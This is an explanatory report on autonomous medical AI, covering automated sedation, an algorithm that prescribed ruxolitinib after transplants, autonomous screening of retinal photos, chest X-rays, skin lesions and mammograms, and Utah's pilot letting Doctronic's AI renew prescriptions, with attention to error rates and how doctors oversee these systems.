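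Anaesthetists opposed Sedasys, arguing that sedation can deepen unexpectedly and that whoever gives propofol must be able to rescue a patient who stops breathing. They also stood to lose work. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* put the potential US market at 15 million procedures. According to 2013 figures from The Wall Street Journal, an anaesthetist added $600 to $2,000 to the cost of a procedure, and Sedasys would add about $150.

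Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 after poor sales, not because of a series of injuries. Safety explains the FDA's refusal and its conditions better than it explains the company's decision. The concern about rescuing patients was reasonable because propofol, unlike midazolam and opioids, has no antidote, although it wears off within minutes.

Clinics had little financial reason to buy Sedasys. A clinic where nurses already gave midazolam would have paid extra for it. A clinic that used anaesthetists could have saved insurers money but saved little itself, because insurers often paid the anaesthetist separately. An independent endoscopy centre that bought the machine to do without an anaesthetist still had to keep one in the building. This requirement protected both patients and anaesthetists' jobs, which makes it hard to separate safety from money and professional interest.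 Poor sales most directly explain the withdrawal of Sedasys, and the requirement probably contributed to them.

### A transplant drug that an algorithm prescribed

After a transplant of blood-forming stem cells, the donor's immune cells may attack the patient's skin, gut and liver. This is called acute graft-versus-host disease, and severe cases can be fatal. Ruxolitinib suppresses the immune system and may help prevent the disease, but it can also lower blood counts and leave the patient open to infection, so doctors would like to give it only to patients who are likely to need it.

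Researchers in Tianjin, China, built an algorithm called daGOAT to identify those patients and let it prescribe the drug. *The Clinician's Veto* describes their study as the only published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing known to its authors. The algorithm tracked more than 140 changing measurements for each patient, according to *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (Chen and Gale, 2026), a commentary by two of the researchers.

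The Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital's registry entry for the trial, *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, lists 115 participants and no comparison group. Patients at high predicted risk were to take 5 milligrams of ruxolitinib twice a day, and those at moderate risk half as much, until at least day 60 after the transplant. Low-risk patients would receive only the usual preventive drugs. If a patient's white blood cell count fell dangerously low, the doctor could halve the dose or stop the drug.

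Doctors could change or decline any prescription. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Chen, 2025), a protocol for a survey of Chinese doctors, describes the general procedure. The AI writes a prescription, and the system carries it out automatically if the doctor considers it safe, reasonable and economical. The doctor therefore has to approve the prescription, even though the researchers call the AI autonomous. The AI still makes the first decision, and the doctor needs a reason to depart from it.

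Chen and Gale report that most physicians and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe. The doctors may have agreed because the prescriptions were good, or because they had no basis for a veto. Chen and Gale cite a study in which cancer specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient to judge a treatment, but their recommendations depended on only three or four. A doctor who relies on so few facts cannot rework a forecast based on 140 measurements. The doctor can still spot an infection, a drug interaction or a falling blood count, so the veto is a much better check on whether the drug is safe for the patient than on whether the patient needs it.

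Chen and Gale conclude that the most sophisticated systems are safe only when used by skilled physicians, who must be competent to evaluate the advice. This requirement is in tension with the algorithm's usefulness, which comes from taking account of more than a skilled physician can.

The trial could not show whether the prescriptions helped, because it had no comparison group to indicate how many of the treated patients would have developed severe disease without them. The researchers have planned a randomised trial of 438 patients to find out. In May, the trial tracker Syfrah (2026) listed it as not yet recruiting. The algorithm will make its predictions between days 17 and 23 after the transplant, and the control group will receive standard prevention. The main outcome is severe disease within 100 days. The new trial will measure the benefit of the algorithm and the doctors together.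 To measure what the veto adds, the researchers would also have to track outcomes for patients whose prescriptions doctors changed.

### Doses from language models

daGOAT makes one kind of prediction about one drug. A large language model can suggest a dose of almost any drug, which gives it many more ways to be wrong.

Arithmetic errors are the easiest to fix, since a model can pass the numbers to an ordinary calculator. Choosing the right numbers is harder. Doctors often dose carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, with a formula that adds 25 to the patient's kidney filtration rate and multiplies the result by a target exposure. With a target of 5 and a filtration rate of 60, the dose is 425 milligrams. If the model takes an old filtration rate of 100 from the record, it will correctly calculate a dose of 625 milligrams, which is almost 50% higher but would be ordinary for a different patient.

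Recent tests suggest that models are useful for checking prescriptions but miss many errors. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety in 16 clinical specialties* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 91 prescribing errors in invented cases. Pharmacists working with a model were 61 percent accurate, better than either alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists without the model.

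*First, Do NOHARM* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, tested 31 models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. It covered treatment and testing in general, so it is only indirect evidence about doses. Advice from the worst models could cause severe harm in about 22 percent of cases, while the best models were safer than the generalist physicians in the study. Roughly three quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

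Developers have since replaced many of the models in both studies with more capable ones, so the error rates are probably out of date. The finding about omissions may hold for longer, because it concerns what a reviewer can see. A doctor asked to approve a dose sees the dose on the screen, but not the kidney test that the model never requested.

### Why these doses still have a person attached

Whether a clinician stays involved depends partly on how soon a device can detect and correct a mistake, not only on the size of the dose. A clinician is involved even with a 5-milligram tablet of ruxolitinib, which is a small dose. An insulin pump holds enough insulin to kill the wearer, but it gets a new glucose reading every few minutes and can adjust its delivery. A radiotherapy machine can measure the radiation it delivers, but no sensor measures the harm to a spinal cord. If the contour is wrong,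 the machine may deliver the plan perfectly to the wrong tissue, and the damage may take months to appear, by which time it is usually permanent.

When an algorithm recommends a preventive drug, an error may never show in the individual patient. If someone takes ruxolitinib and stays well, the drug may have prevented the disease, or the patient might not have developed it anyway. Doctors therefore can't judge the algorithm from individual cases, which is a strong argument for testing it in a randomised trial rather than relying on their veto.

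The Sedasys sedation system had the continuous measurements that radiotherapy and transplant medicine lack, and its drug, propofol, wears off quickly. The FDA still wanted an anaesthesia professional nearby, because stopping the drug does not immediately restart a patient's breathing. Someone may have to open the airway and squeeze air into the lungs, whereas an insulin pump user with low glucose can usually eat some sugar.

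Waiting for a clinician is also more practical in a hospital than with a pump at home. An oncologist may approve one plan for 33 sessions, and a transplant doctor has time to think about a drug that the patient will take for weeks. Waiting is less practical in online adaptive radiotherapy, where every session has a new plan and the patient has to lie still until someone approves it.

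## Screening and diagnosis without a doctor's reading

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a doctor looking at them. It was the first autonomous diagnostic system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. In Europe, companies have since won permission for software that acts alone on chest X-rays, skin lesions and mammograms that look normal or harmless, and passes the rest to a specialist.

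### An eye test in the family doctor's office

Diabetic retinopathy damages the small blood vessels of the retina. Treatment works best at an early stage, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. IDx-DR moves the test to the clinic where patients already get their diabetes care. Its maker is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the system as LumineticsCore, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*.

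A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are good enough, and the staff member retakes them if they are not. A second algorithm looks for signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits and combines them into a single result, which is either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy or that the software did not detect it.

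Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system at 10 primary care sites on 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, the operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer took wider stereo pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers graded these without seeing the software's result, so the trial compared the software with a stricter standard than an ordinary eye examination.

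For 819 patients, both the software and the experts reached a result.

| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts found mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The trial deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. After a correction for this, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 percent that the company had discussed with the FDA.

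The software missed about one case in eight, mostly milder ones, and caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught between 33 and 73 percent of cases. Abràmoff, who founded the company, had a stake in the result, but an outside reading centre did the grading.

The 819 patients do not include 33 whose photographs the software could not read, ten of whom had the disease. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found a similar weakness in practice, with lower accuracy when patients without a usable picture were counted.

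The authorisation covers only adults aged 22 or over with diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it originally allowed only one model of camera. The Hospitalist says that clinics should not use the system to detect rapidly progressing retinopathy. The software also doesn't check for other eye diseases. It flagged five of the 11 trial patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, but only because it classified them as having retinopathy. An eye specialist might have noticed the other six.

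If the result is positive, the family doctor refers the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the eye and decides on treatment. If it is negative, the software recommends another test in a year, as BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* reports. If there is no result, the clinic must repeat the test or refer the patient. The family doctor passes on the result but doesn't have to interpret the photographs.

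The company has said it accepts liability for the system's wrong diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance for them. The FDA did not require either. Its special controls for this type of device cover clinical testing, staff training, software changes and labelling, but not liability.

The FDA has since authorised a competitor, EyeArt. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives EyeArt's sensitivity as 96 percent and its specificity as 88 percent.

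### Why diagnosis came before prescribing

IDx-DR checks only for diabetic retinopathy, and the photographs contain most of the information it needs. Prescribing a drug requires knowing the patient's other medicines, allergies and kidney function, and often what the patient is willing to take. An expert reading of the same eye can show whether IDx-DR was right, so a company can measure its error rate before selling it. No such reading can show whether software was right to prescribe a preventive drug, like the ruxolitinib that the Tianjin algorithm prescribed.

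A false alarm from IDx-DR sends the patient to a specialist, who will not treat a healthy eye, but if a wrong prescription takes effect without a clinician's approval, the patient takes the drug.

A missed case is more worrying because it can go unnoticed. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so a test the following year may still catch it in time if the patient comes back, but the system exists because so many patients don't. The best argument for accepting the risk is that many of these patients would otherwise have had no examination. That argument is weaker for software that replaces a doctor's reading the patient would have had anyway.

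### Chest X-rays with nothing to report

ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, replaces a doctor's reading of some chest X-rays. In 2022 it received a class IIb CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the software reports and signs off adult chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal, and all the others go to a radiologist.

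Reading normal X-rays is the obvious task to automate because there are so many of them. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of chest X-rays that show disease at 1 to 20 percent.

A hospital introduces ChestLink in three steps, according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*. The software first analyses the hospital's old X-rays to show how many it could have reported. It then drafts reports on new X-rays, and hospital and Oxipit staff monitor these drafts. Finally, it reports alone, but only on X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence.

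Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can take over 15 to 40 percent of a department's daily chest X-ray reporting. In a Danish study of 1,529 patients, reported by AuntMinnie, it could have handled up to 28 percent of the normal X-rays without a radiologist. The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, said the team found no X-rays on which the software had made a major mistake. Because the software was cautious, most normal X-rays would still have gone to a radiologist.

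The Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which performs 110,000 chest examinations a year, uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Few people at such check-ups are ill, so there will be few cases of disease for the software to miss.

Hospitals in the United Kingdom may not use ChestLink this way. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign every X-ray report. The report must also address what the image means for the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal, and software that analyzes only the image can't take the smoking or symptoms into account.

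Nash and colleagues support a cautious move towards autonomy, partly because an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. They want radiologists to reread a random sample of the cleared X-rays, as in the proposal for prostate MRI software. They also point out that radiologists who see only difficult cases may tire faster and gradually lose their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like.

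### Suspicious moles in the NHS

Hospitals in England may let software send home a patient with a suspected skin cancer but may not let it sign off a normal chest X-ray, because the UK's radiation rules cover X-rays and not photographs of skin. Whether the rules apply depends on how the image was made, regardless of how dangerous a mistake would be.

DERM, software made by the British company Skin Analytics, has a class III CE mark. A family doctor first refers the patient to the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies it by type. If the lesion has features of several types, DERM assigns it to the most dangerous one. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice to keep watching it and seek help if it changes. If DERM flags the lesion as a possible cancer or pre-cancerous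 growth, a dermatologist reviews the pictures.

In its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended more research before the health service used DERM at all. Its final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allowed DERM's use for three years while the company and hospitals collect evidence. Hospitals must monitor its accuracy, and a health professional must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026, and these conditions still apply.

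Only about 6 percent of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. In data from NHS services that already used DERM, it caught 97 percent of cancers and 95 percent of melanomas, the most dangerous common type. In one study, DERM caught 94 percent of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97 percent. In another, DERM caught 96 percent and dermatologists who saw the patients in person caught 94 percent. Neither study was designed to show that DERM and dermatologists were equivalent.

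Suppose DERM assesses 1,000 people, 60 of whom have cancer. At a sensitivity of 95 percent, it wrongly clears three of the 60. NICE's assessors estimated that a second reading by a health professional would raise sensitivity to about 98 percent, which would reduce the missed cancers to about one. But second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40 to 50 percent of DERM's proposed discharges. Very few of those lesions can have been cancers, so the second reading prevents a few missed cancers but also sends many patients without cancer to a dermatologist.

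The rule for darker skin exists because there is little data. People with black skin made up 1 percent of patients in one of the two studies, and the other included none. The few results available are good, and Skin Analytics argues that doctors are also less accurate on darker skin. Still, the rule typically sends only an extra 2 to 4 percent of patients to a clinician, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*.

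DERM can't assess about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway, for example because they are under a nail, on the sole of a foot or hidden by hair. In *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NHS England expects the software to discharge around 30 percent of cases. It recommends that patients give informed consent, and that hospitals begin with a second reading and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence". The document gives no error rate that a hospital must reach first.

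### Using AI to decide how many radiologists read a scan

Software can also reduce radiologists' work without clearing any patient by itself. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

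*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome. The figures for cancers found and workload come from an earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
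| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They matter because a higher detection rate alone could mean that screening was finding more harmless tumours. The trial aimed to show that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than a fifth. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the trial narrowly met that aim. It gives good evidence that the new arrangement is not much worse, and weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

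A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial did not test an autonomous system. It also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Where to set the threshold

The next step would be to leave the lowest-scoring mammograms unread. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) provides the data to estimate how many cancers this would miss. The researchers ran 99,489 past examinations from Norway's screening programme through Transpara, the product used in MASAI. Radiologists had found cancer in 688 of these examinations, and another 195 were followed by interval cancers.

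A programme with a rule-out threshold would report every scan scoring at or below it as normal. Bergan and colleagues calculate the result for a threshold of 5, and readers can calculate the results for other thresholds from their counts.

| Scores that no radiologist reads | Scans that leave human reading | Cancers missed, of the 688 that radiologists found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,378 (20.5%) | 3 |
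| 1 to 5 | 55,150 (55.4%) | 15 |
| 1 to 7 | 70,447 (70.8%) | 21 |
| 1 to 9 | 89,083 (89.5%) | 71 |

At a threshold of 5, radiologists no longer read more than half the scans, and 15 women with cancer receive a false all-clear, about one for every 3,700 unread scans. Raising the threshold to 7 removes another 15,297 scans and misses six more cancers, or one per 2,550. Raising it to 9 removes a further 18,636 scans and misses 50 more cancers, or one per 373. This last increase clearly misses too many cancers to justify the reading it saves. Whether a threshold of 5 is justified depends on what radiologists do with the time saved.

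Radiologists with fewer scans to read might find cancers that they now miss. Of the 195 interval cancers, 87 came from scans that the software gave a score of 10. If radiologists had caught 15 of those 87, the total number of missed cancers would have stayed the same, though different women would have been harmed. Old scans can't show whether radiologists would have caught them, and some of the tumours may not have been visible yet.

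A programme could also compare the threshold with MASAI's rule, which assigns one reader to scores 1 to 9 and two to a score of 10. Reading each Norwegian scan twice takes 198,978 readings. MASAI's rule would cut this to 109,895, or 45 percent less, close to what the trial measured. If nobody read scores 1 to 5, the total would fall to 54,745, or 72 percent less. So most of the saving is available while a radiologist still looks at every scan. Leaving scores 1 to 5 unread would save about 55,000 more readings but miss up to 15 cancers, some of which a single reader would probably miss too.

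These numbers apply only to one product and one group of women. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran a similar analysis on 114,229 American mammograms with a different model, Mirai. At a threshold that removed 36 percent of the scans from radiologists' reading, Mirai missed 30 cancers that radiologists had caught, twice the Norwegian loss for a smaller reduction in reading. At a threshold that removed 75 percent, it missed 141.

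Bernstein and colleagues then assumed that radiologists would catch 30 percent of the cancers they had previously missed among the remaining scans. If so, the lower threshold causes no net increase in missed cancers, while the higher one still leads to 121 more. They chose 30 percent as an illustration, so hospitals should not rely on that figure until someone has measured the actual rate.

A software update can also change what a threshold means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of Transpara gave 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1 percent for the older version. A programme would have to recheck its threshold after each update.

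### New permissions in 2026

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark for software that applies a rule-out threshold. Vara (2026) describes it as the first breast AI in the world certified to report screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist's review. At least one radiologist reads every scan that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. The certification covers organised screening, not women who come to a doctor with symptoms.

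The evidence for letting Vara's AI clear mammograms alone is weaker than the announcement suggests. Vara cites PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested AI as an aid to double reading, and that radiologists chose when to use it. The study therefore can't show how many cancers the software would miss if nobody read the scans it cleared.

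Vara relies heavily on monitoring after sale. A second system tracks changes in the mammography equipment and in each site's cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, the system returns the site to full radiologist reading. This should catch a sudden failure, such as the software misreading images from a new scanner, but a small decline is harder to detect. A site that screens 2,000 women a month might find about 12 cancers, and that number varies by three or four from month to month by chance. If the software began to miss one extra cancer a month, it would take a long time to notice from the detection rate alone.

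Vara's software is class IIb, like ChestLink, while DERM is class III, even though a missed breast cancer can be as deadly as a missed melanoma. The difference would fit the European guidance if breast cancer counted as "serious" and skin cancer as "critical", but there is no obvious reason to treat them differently. The wording of Rule 11 seems to put both products in class III.

Adoption depends on national screening guidelines, since the CE mark does not require any country to use the software. Vara does not expect programmes to switch at once.

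In the United States, recent FDA decisions on imaging have favoured software that drafts reports. The agency gave Aidoc's First Read its breakthrough designation in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up review but does not permit sale. First Read writes preliminary reports on chest X-rays. A similar product from Harrison.ai received the designation in November, according to the company's *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Both products only write drafts, so a radiologist would still have to approve the final report, even for the kind of normal X-ray that ChestLink signs off by itself in Lithuania.

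## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

People in Utah can renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic, a New York start-up. State officials launched the pilot in December 2025, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and announced it in January in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Doctronic's system covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, while the algorithm in the Tianjin transplant trial prescribed one. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but the plan is for the AI to work without sign-off later.

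### What Utah agreed not to enforce

The pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, in which a state suspends certain rules for a company for a limited time and under agreed conditions. Utah's legislature set up the sandbox for AI in 2024 and put a new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in charge. The office cannot rewrite a rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can only adjust how a rule applies to one company for a set period, mainly to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

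The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Although it is titled a draft, all parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time for any reason.

Under the agreement, the AI may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription. The state's licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. A prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never considered the case. The second promise protects the doctor's licence if the AI makes a mistake,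 but it leaves the licensing authorities with nobody to discipline, although patients can still sue.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a man has no refills left for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Before discussing the request, Doctronic must tell him that he is dealing with an AI, how it will use his data and how he can complain to the state. He creates an account, and an outside company verifies his identity. He then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name on the label matches his.

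Next, the software queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the software asks the man why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about his other medicines and supplements, and whether he has had the blood tests that go with the drug.

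The AI compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal is appropriate, the AI sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, marked as coming from an AI. It may not change the dose or start a new drug. It must escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or fall outside the guidelines. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the order back to a doctor.

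A renewal costs $4. Doctronic says the fee covers identity verification and retrieving records (Medical Economics, 2026), although the agreement requires the company to pay for identity verification itself. Patients the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a doctor.

Much depends on what the man knows about his own health. If his kidneys have deteriorated without causing symptoms, a blood test in his clinic's records may show it, but Surescripts won't. A pharmacist could catch other problems. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist, unlike the AI, can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril. The agreement doesn't require pharmacists to do this.

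### Two ways to count to 250

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

In the terms used for other medical AI, phase one is sign-off and phase two is retrospective review. In phase three, the system works autonomously but escalates some cases, and doctors check a sample of its work.

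The pilot agreement and Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) give the 250 as a number of patients. But Medical Economics reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the same design in November.

If the rule requires 250 patients for each of the nine drug classes, doctors would have to sign off 2,250 times before every class had left phase one. If it requires 250 in total, that averages little more than one patient per drug, so the AI could begin renewing some drugs without sign-off before any doctor had checked how it handled them.

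If doctors found no dangerous errors among 250 patients, that would be limited evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be as high as about 12 dangerous renewals per 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Counting 250 patients separately for each drug class would give this much assurance about each class, though a class can mix drugs with very different risks.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. State officials have since made the condition slightly firmer, writing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins.

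The sources also differ on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. With a 10 percent sample, most cases would go unreviewed in the first phase in which the AI acts before a doctor has looked.

### Risk assigned drug by drug

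Doctronic proposed a formulary, the list of drugs the pilot would be allowed to handle, and clinicians working with the state had several riskier drugs removed before launch. The signed version lists 192 drugs. Many are mild, such as vitamin D, antihistamines and laxatives, but it also includes antidepressants, diabetes tablets and drugs for heart failure.

The formulary excludes controlled substances, short courses of antibiotics and injectable drugs such as insulin. Axios also lists painkillers as excluded, but ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib are on the formulary, so this must mean controlled painkillers such as opioids. Warfarin is also absent, which fits the state's claim that it excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

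The list did include two newer anticoagulants, apixaban and rivaroxaban. They need less monitoring than warfarin but can still cause fatal bleeding, and ISMP classifies anticoagulants as high-alert medications. Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards publicly objected to these and several other drugs. On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded with a memorandum proposing separate rules for them.

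| Drug | Main concern | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Can itself cause dangerous rhythms | Remove it from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Bleeding | Ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate on any "yes"; limit the first fill to 30 days; require a doctor's visit at about day 90, a doctor's review twice a year after that, and current laboratory results |
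| Corticosteroids, such as prednisone and methylprednisolone | High blood sugar, bone loss and suppressed adrenal glands | Ban autonomous renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for blood pressure | Disturbed salt levels in the blood | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

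This grades risk more finely than European or American device law, both of which grade the product as a whole. The rules also depend on more than severity. Flecainide is dangerous for someone who has had a heart attack, and a patient may have had one since the last prescription, so the old prescription is poor evidence that a new one is safe. Chlorthalidone can lower potassium without obvious symptoms, and a blood test detects this sooner than a conversation would. A short course of prednisone is meant to end, so it usually should not be renewed.

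Anticoagulants are harder because refusing to renew them is also dangerous. A patient with an irregular heartbeat who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke. If the AI withholds the drug because a lab result is out of date, someone has to quickly obtain a new result or make an exception. The office proposes that a doctor take over when a patient reports a warning sign, but it does not explain what happens to a patient who reports none and only lacks a current test.

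The proposals also lack specific rules for ticagrelor, another drug on the formulary that prevents clots, and for furosemide and torsemide, which can lower potassium as chlorthalidone does. The office seems to have started from the drugs that board members complained about instead of reviewing all 192. The new rules are also hard to reconcile with the office's statement that the formulary excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. Nonalgorithmic also identifies levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, as formulary drugs that need blood tests for safe use.

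Utah officials later told the medical board, in the slides *Healthcare AI*, that they had removed one drug and clarified the process for others. The slides do not name the drug, but it was probably flecainide.

### How else people get refills

The main question in the memorandum was whether Doctronic should have to obtain medical records from a patient's usual doctor. Those records may contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital letters. For example, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder matters for a patient who takes an antidepressant, but the patient may not mention it.

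The office argued that many ordinary refills happen without this information. In Utah, a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation if the pharmacy has the prescription on file and the drug is not a controlled substance. The refill is limited to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Most other states have similar rules. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met and whose records they usually can't see. In ordinary clinics, a covering doctor may work through a queue of refill requests with little review of each. The office concluded that requiring full records would hold the AI to a higher standard than several existing services meet.

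It then concedes that the comparison is "not a complete defense". A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and usually prescribes a short course. Doctronic's AI has only a text conversation and a record of past prescriptions. It handles long-term illness, where changes over time matter most and where, by the office's account, missing information does the most harm.

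This is a significant concession. An emergency refill also covers a patient until the prescriber is available, while a 90-day renewal can replace contact with the prescriber. The telehealth comparison is closer, but it shows only that the state already tolerates renewals based on little information. The office cites no figures on how often such renewals harm patients.

The office considered three options. It could require the records unless the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment, have Doctronic recommend one or the other and record why a patient declined, or leave the pilot unchanged. It chose the recommendation, partly because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care doctor and might lose access under a stricter rule. But the requirement would have let those patients have the free appointment instead, so it would have excluded only people who refused both or could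 not manage either.

The office also argued that a doctor already reviewed every renewal in phase one. That was true in May, but it doesn't help decide what information the AI should have once doctors stop reviewing every renewal.

The office's best argument is that some patients get no refill at all. It cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. People also skip medicines for reasons such as cost and side effects, so quicker renewals can prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug, causes about 30 percent of the problem.

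### The first nine months

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's decisions during the first five months, and the state published the results in May. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small.

The doctor who first reviewed a recommended renewal agreed with the AI 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, and a colleague reviewed the renewal and usually approved it. Doctronic quotes a figure of 97 percent, which counts every renewal that at least one of the two doctors approved.

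The second look could only raise the agreement rate, because no colleague re-examined the renewals that the first doctor had approved. In 3 percent of cases, both doctors had reservations. If the second doctors had seen every case and also objected to 9 percent, another 6 percent would have been renewals that the first doctor had approved, and both doctors would have approved only 85 percent. The 91 percent figure is more informative because it shows that a single doctor, doing the job that the AI would take over, would have asked for more information in 9 percent of cases.

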